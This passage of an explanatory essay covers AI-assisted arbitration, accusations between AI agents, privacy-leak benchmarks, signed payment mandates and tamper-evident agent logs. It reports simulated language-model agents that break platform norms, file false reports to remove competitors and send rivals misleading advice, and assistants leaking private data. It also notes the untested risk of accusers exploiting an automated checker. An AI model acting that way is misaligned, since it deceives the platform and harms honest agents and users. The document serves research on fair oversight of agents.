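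A more promising argument is that the arbitrator let a machine decide. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a party accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute in 2024, before the AI Arbitrator existed. A federal court in California dismissed the challenge for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025, so it never ruled on the accusation.

A Canadian court has gone further and annulled an award because the arbitrator had relied on legal authorities that did not exist, apparently invented by an AI tool. Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court decided the case, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), on 22 April 2026. The law firm BLG (2026) summarises the standard as allowing AI to assist the decision-maker but never replace them. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* stresses that the use of AI was not in itself the ground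 for annulment. The case therefore offers little help to a party whose arbitrator checked every source but trusted a misleading summary of the facts.

The association's best defence is that parties who choose the service agree to let the system make a "preliminary decision", which the arbitrator then reviews and revises as needed. Akin thinks this agreement reduces the risk of a successful challenge but may not remove it, especially abroad. The New York Convention, the treaty under which countries enforce each other's awards, covers awards "made by arbitrators", and a court could also refuse enforcement on public policy grounds.

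The same wording may conflict with California law. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) explains that, from 1 January 2027, arbitrators there may not delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. The association maintains that only the human decides, but in its rules it calls the system's contribution a preliminary decision. Mayer Brown leaves open whether consent, narrow eligibility and human review will satisfy the courts. Horton notes that a complete state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law.

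An arbitrator who wants to show that the decision was their own could read the submissions and write down findings on the disputed facts before opening the system's analysis. The notes would also reduce anchoring, since the arbitrator would have an independent answer to compare with the draft. The procedure does not require the notes, and writing them would take some of the time the service is meant to save.

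## Accusations between AI agents and structured records of their actions

The AI Arbitrator serves two parties who chose it. AI agents that advertise, trade or share a resource on the same platform may have no arbitrator, and the platform may instead ask them to report each other's violations. An agent that gains from a rival's removal then has a reason to accuse the rival, whether or not the rival broke a rule.

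### Shared labels need shared facts

In 2012 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast modelled how a group keeps order when ordinary members do most of the punishing. Punishing takes effort, and one member's criticism or boycott achieves little unless others join in, so members need to know what the others will punish. In the model, they learn this from a *classification institution*, which *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) describes as a source that labels all behaviour either "punishable" or "not punishable", with labels that are common knowledge in the group. The institution could be a chief, a group of elders or a court. It works if no member gains by switching to private labels while everyone else follows the shared ones.

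But shared labels coordinate only people who agree on what happened. Write C(F) for the label that the institution gives to the facts F. In the dispute over the office chairs, the buyer believes one set of facts, F_b, and the seller another, F_s. Both can accept the same institution and still get

C(F_b) ≠ C(F_s).

Other traders would then have to decide whom to believe before deciding whom to avoid. So the group also needs facts that all sides accept, or at least agree to treat as settled.

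Sometimes nobody has to investigate because everyone can see the facts. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, discuss the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men make arrows between 1.4 and 1.7 metres long and use only dark feathers. One man makes 2.3-metre arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. Most rules are harder to apply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even with a numerical speed limit, someone may have to ask whether visibility was poor or children were nearby.

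### Three simulated platforms

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested what happens when the agents themselves make the accusations. They built three simulations in which language-model agents compete under written norms.

| Setting | What an agent does | What it earns | Source of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Advertises an assigned product | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
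| Chatbot service | Answers the same request as a rival | A point if users prefer its answer | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishing | Takes up to 100 fish a round from a shared lake | The fish it catches | A United Nations code for fisheries |

Each simulation ran for up to 15 rounds. In any round, an agent could report others by giving their numbers and a reason in its own words. An agent that the platform removed earned nothing more.

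Half the agents in each simulation were "bad". Some were models trained on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to advertising, fishing or reporting. Others were prompted to win at all costs, and some versions of the prompt added a hint or an explicit instruction to misuse the reports. The "good" agents were either models given matching training on good advice and secure code or models given a friendly prompt.

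The badly trained agents broke the norms more often than the good ones, and in the social media and chatbot settings a much larger share of their reports was false. One wrote that it would report a rival because "their product seems to be a direct competitor to mine". Nobody had trained them to make false reports. In the chatbot setting, though, every agent's prompt included a reminder to think about its place on the leaderboard and whether its last opponent had broken a norm. Ye and Steinhardt added that reminder because agents had rarely reported anyone. Since all the agents received it, it cannot explain the difference between the good and bad ones, but it may have increased the number of false reports.

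In the fishing setting, the same badly trained agents made mostly accurate reports, probably because removing an overfisher leaves more fish in the lake, whereas removing any competitor on social media frees up votes. Their accuracy depended on what they stood to gain, so an accuser's good record in one setting is weak evidence that it can be trusted in another.

Under the simplest rule, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. When the population included badly trained agents, this rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the social media and chatbot settings. It worked better in the fishing setting until Ye and Steinhardt replaced the trained agents with ones prompted to win at all costs. Those agents reported others so indiscriminately that the platform removed most of the population within three rounds.

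### Two models that check for violations

To call a report "false", someone must know what the accused agent did. Ye and Steinhardt had GPT-5-mini label every agent after the simulation. It read the norms and the agent's last three rounds of output, including its written reasoning, and answered "violation", "no violation" or "uncertain". They then compared these labels with those from a more expensive check, in which GPT-5.4 read whole transcripts with a detailed set of instructions. The two agreed on 81 to 89% of agents. If both had assigned labels at random, each using every label as often as it actually did, they would have agreed on 51 to 55%.

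The last two columns of this table follow from the counts in the paper and treat the costlier check as correct.

| Setting | Agreement | Violators that GPT-5-mini missed | Agents it cleared that were violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 88.8% | 24% | 13% |
| Chatbot service | 80.8% | 20% | 28% |
| Fishing | 81.5% | 24% | 37% |

GPT-5-mini rarely flagged a compliant agent as a violator but missed a fifth to a quarter of the violators, so Ye and Steinhardt call their violation rates conservative. These misses inflate the count of false accusations, however. If GPT-5-mini overlooked a violation, an accurate report of it was counted as false, and the agent, if removed, was counted as innocent. The result for social media is the most reliable, since only 13% of the agents GPT-5-mini cleared there were violators.

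A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, checked reports during the simulations, so the agreement of 81 to 89% does not apply to these checks. Ye and Steinhardt chose it because a large model would cost too much at scale. It received the norms, the accused agent's visible actions over three rounds and the accuser's stated reason, but not the accused agent's private reasoning, which a real platform would not normally have.

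This checker had a better record of events than most judges of human quarrels have, because the platform had stored the posts themselves. But the prompt also contained the accuser's reason, next to the posts. In the rewriting experiments, leaving the original message in view weakened the correction, and a clever accuser might exploit the same weakness here. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that they did not test attacks aimed at the checker.

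The record also lacked the messages that the accused agent received. In the chatbot setting, some bad agents privately sent rivals misleading advice. One told its opponent to say only that the United States should admit no more immigrants. If the opponent had complied, the checker would have received the answer without the message that prompted it.

### Reliability scores for accusers

Checking each report before acting on it made the removals more accurate in nearly every simulation. But the platform still had to check every report, and an agent whose report failed could try again in the next round without penalty. Removing agents whose reports failed stopped these repeat attempts, but also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake.

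Ye and Steinhardt's better solution gives every agent a reliability score,

r = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f),

where v is the number of its reports that the checker confirmed and f the number that it rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3. The platform adds up the scores of all agents that report the same target and runs the checker only when the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough, but an agent with a failed report behind it needs a second report to get a check.

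An agent can abuse this version by mixing accurate reports with false ones. The stronger version therefore replaces f with

k × (1 + 2 + … + f),

so that each further false report costs more than the last. Take an agent with ten confirmed reports and ten rejected ones. Under the first formula its score is 0.52. With k = 3, the growing penalty brings it down to 0.07, and the platform practically ignores it.

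The next table covers the badly trained agents. Each score measures how well a method separates violators from compliant agents. Removing agents at random scores 1, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Social media | Chatbot service | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove the author of a failed report | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
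| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

At its best, this approach removed the same share of violators as the simplest rule while removing half as many compliant agents. Growing penalties ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. But when prompts openly told the chatbot agents to misuse reports, removing agents that filed failed reports scored 6.83, against 1.83 for growing penalties.

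Scoring accusers is compatible with the requirement that a verdict should not depend on who asks, as long as the platform uses the score only to decide whether to open a case and never passes it to the checker. However, an agent with a bad history may be unable to get a true complaint heard. The checker's mistakes also affect the score, because an honest accuser's score falls when the checker wrongly rejects an accurate report.

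The simulations give a strong reason not to treat an accusation as the record, even though they divide agents into good and bad, which real platforms cannot do. Under the simplest rule, F consisted entirely of the accuser's claim, and the rule failed wherever false accusations benefited the agents making them. Every improved rule treated the accusation as a reason to investigate and took the facts from stored posts. A reliability score can help the judge decide which accusations to investigate, but where no independent trace exists, it is only a basis for preferring one agent's account over another's.

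### Five fields for a flow of information

The agents wrote their reasons in free text, which let them choose what to mention. A template limits that choice by asking the same questions about every act. Research on privacy already has one. *Contextual integrity*, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, judges whether information flows in line with the norms of its social setting. It describes each flow with five fields:

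- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person whom the information is about
- the type of information
- the *transmission principle*, meaning the condition under which the information moves

*Privacy Bias in Language Models* (2024) gives the standard example, in which a patient shares their own medical data with a doctor for a check-up. If the recipient is instead the patient's employer, a different norm applies to the same data. *Context Reasoner* (2025) turns this idea into a formal check, under which an information flow complies if at least one permitted condition holds for its sender, subject, recipient and type.

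*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the template to test language models. It collected 493 descriptions of information flows that violate a privacy norm, drawn from US regulations, research papers and crowdworkers. At least two of three annotators had to agree that a case was sensitive. The models then had to answer a question of fixed form: is it acceptable for this sender to share this subject's information of this type with this recipient in this way? The wording leaves no room to argue for either side and does not identify who is asking.

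GPT-4 expanded each description into a short story. Its drafts often contained words such as "sensitive" or "confidential", which gave away the answer, so Shao and colleagues had a program detect those words and a model remove them. The word "concealed" has the same effect in a record about the chairs.

In a third version, the model played an assistant that had already read a user's emails and calendar and had to write the final message. In one case, John's calendar shows a lunch with a recruiter, and the assistant is writing to John's manager. Mentioning the lunch would violate a norm, but it would be acceptable if the assistant had learned about John's plans from the transcript of a meeting that the manager attended. The verdict can therefore depend on where the assistant learned a fact.

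Even with instructions to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked information in 25.68% of these tasks and Llama-3-70B in 38.69%. The better models did well on the fixed questions, but the right answer to every one was "no", so a model that forbade everything would have had a perfect score.

### Extracting the fields before judging them

*Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method close to the two-step scheme. Before writing its message, the assistant must list every flow of information with all five fields, then decide whether sharing is appropriate for each flow and give a short reason. With GPT-4o, leaks fell from 33.06% to 8.32% of tasks, while the average helpfulness score dropped only from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3.

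Replacing the model's own list with the correct one from the dataset cut GPT-4o's leaks further, to 4.26%, and those of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, from 15.91% to 9.76%. A better record therefore improved the decisions of an unchanged judge. But the dataset lists only flows that violate a norm, so part of the gain may have come from the list indicating where the violations were.

A correct record did not always prevent a leak. Wang and colleagues read all 36 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 still leaked after using the method. The model missed the flow in only 3 of them. In 18 it listed the flow correctly but wrongly judged it acceptable, and in 11 it judged the flow correctly but leaked the information anyway. The other 4 were problems with the scoring. The 11 cases are a reason to check that a model judge's final verdict matches its earlier findings.

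Newer tests let the agent collect the facts itself. In *AgentPrivArena* (2026), the agent must search working services to find private records. *AgentCIScope* (2026) covers 936 tasks and traces each leaked item from the service where the agent read it to the service where it ended up. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), whose method passed 86% of the older PrivacyLens cases, treats such prepared cases as useful sanity checks that miss what happens over many steps. Wang and colleagues had found the same on a smaller scale, with OpenAI's o3 leaking in 17.4% of prepared cases and 26.3% of live ones, where failed and repeated searches cluttered the record.

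The template has gaps. *IDP-Bench* (2026) concerns information about several people at once, which does not fit a single "subject" field. *Position* (2025), a critique of this research, objects that many studies fill in the roles but leave out the purposes and values that the norms serve. Two hospitals could produce identical entries for a flow that helps treat a patient in one and sell insurance in the other. A fixed template also does not make the judge consistent. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes that models' judgments of these norms still change with small variations.

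Four of the five fields usually describe events that a log can record. The transmission principle is harder to record neutrally because a phrase like "with the patient's consent" may be the point in dispute. A neutral record would quote what the patient signed or said.

### Signed mandates for purchases

A purchase by an agent raises the same problem, because the buyer may deny having authorised it. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give merchants proof of what a user allowed an agent to buy. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Google has since handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in.

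The protocol uses signed documents called *mandates*. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and a payment mandate covers how it pays. An *open* mandate lists the user's conditions before the agent has found anything, and a *closed* one authorises a particular order. When the user will be away during the purchase, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes these steps:

1. The agent repeats back to the user what it thinks it should buy, and drafts the conditions as open mandates.
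2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code and not on a language model, shows the conditions to the user. The user approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the surface signs them.
3. The agent finds the goods, and the merchant signs a checkout with the items and prices.
4. The agent signs closed mandates. Each contains a *hash* of the checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text.
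5. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and conditions and return signed receipts.

If the user is present, the trusted surface shows the finished order and the user approves it directly.

Some of these checks need no model judge. In an example from the documentation, the user wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A program can reject an order for two pairs of shoes. In another example, the user wants concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. A program can check the price, but someone still has to decide whether the seats are "close", which is a mixed question.

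For the chairs, the signed checkout could settle the main factual dispute. If it includes the delivery charge, the buyer can no longer argue that the charge first appeared after the agent confirmed. If it does not, the seller has signed a document that contradicts its own account. This depends on how the merchant itemises the order. The documentation's sample checkout, for a pair of sneakers, lists a price of $199, a total of $199 and "Standard Shipping", with no separate line for delivery.

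The mandates would not settle whether the limit included delivery. A payment mandate can contain a budget, and a program that compared a budget of 500 dollars with a payment of 515 would refuse the payment. It would therefore count delivery toward the limit even if the company had never considered the question. This is fine if the screen said "500 dollars in total, including delivery", because the company then chose the rule in advance.

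The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, lists the checks to run in a dispute. After someone recomputes the hashes and verifies the signatures, the mandates can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". That description is generous, because a signature shows that the agent received a checkout but not that the model noticed, for example, a line about delivery. The specification also leaves open how the agent works out what the user wants. If the agent misunderstands the request and the user approves the screen without reading it, the signatures will be valid even though the purchase is wrong.

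Who signed also matters. In one permitted arrangement, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key instead of the user's. If the user later complains that the agent misrepresented the request, the main evidence that the user approved it comes from that company, the other party to the complaint.

### Logs that an agent cannot quietly rewrite

Mandates cover the purchase but not everything the agent did before it. To see the rest, a judge needs a *trace*, a running log of what the agent received and did. *AIVS* (2026) notes that common tracing tools give no cryptographic guarantee that a log is complete, unmodified or authentic. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but does not prescribe a format.

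Several engineers proposed formats in 2026. Their proposals are Internet-Drafts, working papers that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, and none is yet a standard.

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes compulsory fields for the agent's identity, the kind of action, its outcome and a level of trust. A hash chain links the entries. In a typical chain, entry e_n has the hash

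h_n = H(e_n, h_{n−1}),

where H is the hashing function. Each hash depends on the one before, so anyone who alters an old entry has to recompute all the later ones. If someone outside the company holds a copy of the latest hash, the change becomes obvious. The chain cannot reveal that an entry was false when the system wrote it, or that the system never wrote an entry at all. The trust level also needs care. It sounds more like an assessment than an event, and an assessment of the agent could sway a model judge just as a sympathetic portrait can sway a human one.

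In *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026), the platform that issued the agent's identity signs the log entries, so the agent cannot forge or omit them. The entries record when an agent was created, changed status or lost its identity, but not what it bought. The platform may also have a stake in the dispute. If the buyer runs the platform, the seller has little reason to accept the log without other evidence.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, find that existing logs often capture isolated events but do not consistently show who delegated a task to whom, what the user wanted or how the agent's permissions changed. This is the most important gap for disputes about authority. They propose linking these details to the actions that followed. Without such links, a log might show that an agent placed an order at 10:14 and that somebody lowered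 its limit that day, but not which limit applied at 10:14.

### A completed template for the chair order

Fields from these formats can be combined into a short record, although none of the formats was designed for judging whether an agent broke a rule. Suppose the purchasing agent is software, the buyer kept the agent's trace, and the seller kept its own server log.

| Field | Entry | Source of evidence | Agreed or disputed |
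|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The purchasing agent | Buyer's trace; seller's order record | Agreed |
| Principal | The company that gave the agent its instruction | Company's settings | Agreed |
| Authority given | The instruction allowed spending of "up to 500 dollars on office chairs" | Stored text of the instruction | Wording agreed; meaning disputed |
| Action | The agent sent a confirmation for chairs priced at 480 dollars | Buyer's trace; seller's server log | Agreed |
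| Time | The seller received the confirmation at 10:14:32 on 12 May | Seller's server log | Agreed |
| What the agent could see | The seller sent a page with the line "Delivery: 35 dollars" at 10:14:20. The text that reached the model contained the price but not that line. | Seller's server log for the first sentence; buyer's trace for the second | Disputed |
| Effect | The seller billed the company 515 dollars | Invoice | Agreed |

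Both sentences in the disputed row could be true. The buyer's browsing tool may have shortened the page and cut the line about delivery before passing the text to the model. A form with a single yes-or-no box for whether the page showed the charge would have hidden this possibility. If the tool did cut the line, the judge may need a rule about who bears the risk when the buyer's own tool drops part of a page.

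Evidence and agreement need separate columns because they vary from row to row. Putting the whole table under a single heading such as "agreed facts" would repeat the mistake in the insurance case, where a model listed two contradictory theft dates under that heading. If nobody has evidence for a field, the writer should enter "unknown" so that the judge can treat it as a gap, like those in the Colorado claims.

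The same form would improve the reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, though nobody seems to have tested this. An accuser would name the post and the norm it supposedly broke, and the platform would fill in the rest from its own files, including the private messages that the accused agent had received. The accuser could still choose which posts to report but would no longer describe them.

### Authority and intent

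In the row for authority, stating what the agent was authorized to do would answer the question that the judge has to decide, even if the statement looks factual. "The agent had authority to spend 480 dollars plus delivery" decides the case for the seller, and "500 dollars in total" decides it for the buyer. The entry therefore quotes the instruction. Quotation works less well when the authority comes from past practice. If the company had paid for delivery on top of the limit in earlier orders without objecting, the record should list those orders with their dates and amounts, and leave the judge to decide whether they widened the agent's authority.

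Verbs in the action row can cause the same trouble. "The agent accepted the seller's terms" is a legal conclusion, while "the agent sent a confirmation" describes what happened.

The template deliberately has no row for intent, because "the agent tried to stay within its limit" and "the agent ignored its limit" are inferences. The record should instead quote the evidence for such inferences, which consists of instructions, messages and the agent's written reasoning. An entry might read, "Before confirming, the agent wrote that 480 dollars was below the limit." This records what the agent wrote, which is only weak evidence of why it acted.

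The absence of written reasoning proves even less. Some of the badly trained agents in the reporting experiments wrote that they wanted to eliminate a competitor, but Ye and Steinhardt treat these cases as a lower bound, since an agent can have a strategy without writing it down. A rule that depends on intent will therefore be easier to enforce against agents that explain themselves. Where possible, the rule should refer to something observable, such as whether the agent reported a rival without identifying a post that broke a norm.

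The payment industry uses the word "intent" more freely. According to IBM's *AI gets a wallet*, an early version of Google's protocol had an "intent mandate". The current version instead has open mandates with lists of conditions. Mastercard and Google still call a related standard Verifiable Intent. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes it as a record of what an agent was told to do and when. A label such as "instruction given" would be more accurate and less likely to lead a model judge to assume that the user wanted whatever the instruction permitted.

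### What logs cannot establish

Even complete and authentic logs of the chair order show what text reached the model, but not whether the model used the line about delivery in its decision. An engineer could rerun the agent with and without that line. If it confirms equally often both ways, the line probably made little difference. The test requires the same model version and instructions, which the company may have replaced by the time the dispute begins.

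Logs also omit anything that happened outside the system that kept them. For example, a manager may have told the seller by telephone that delivery would cost extra. The logs would not include the call, and a judge who assumed they were complete would conclude that nobody had mentioned the charge. The parties should therefore be able to add outside evidence before the record closes.

Two logs may show the same events in different orders. In the chair case, the confirmation came 12 seconds after the page. If the times came from two computers whose clocks differed by 20 seconds, the confirmation could appear to come first. The template avoids this by taking both times from the seller's server, but then the seller controls all the evidence of timing. A signed checkout would be better, because the agent can only sign a hash of a document that already exists.

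Finally, somebody has to keep the evidence. The specification for Google's protocol does not cover how evidence is retained or retrieved, so a platform that expects disputes should state in its rules how long each side must keep its logs.
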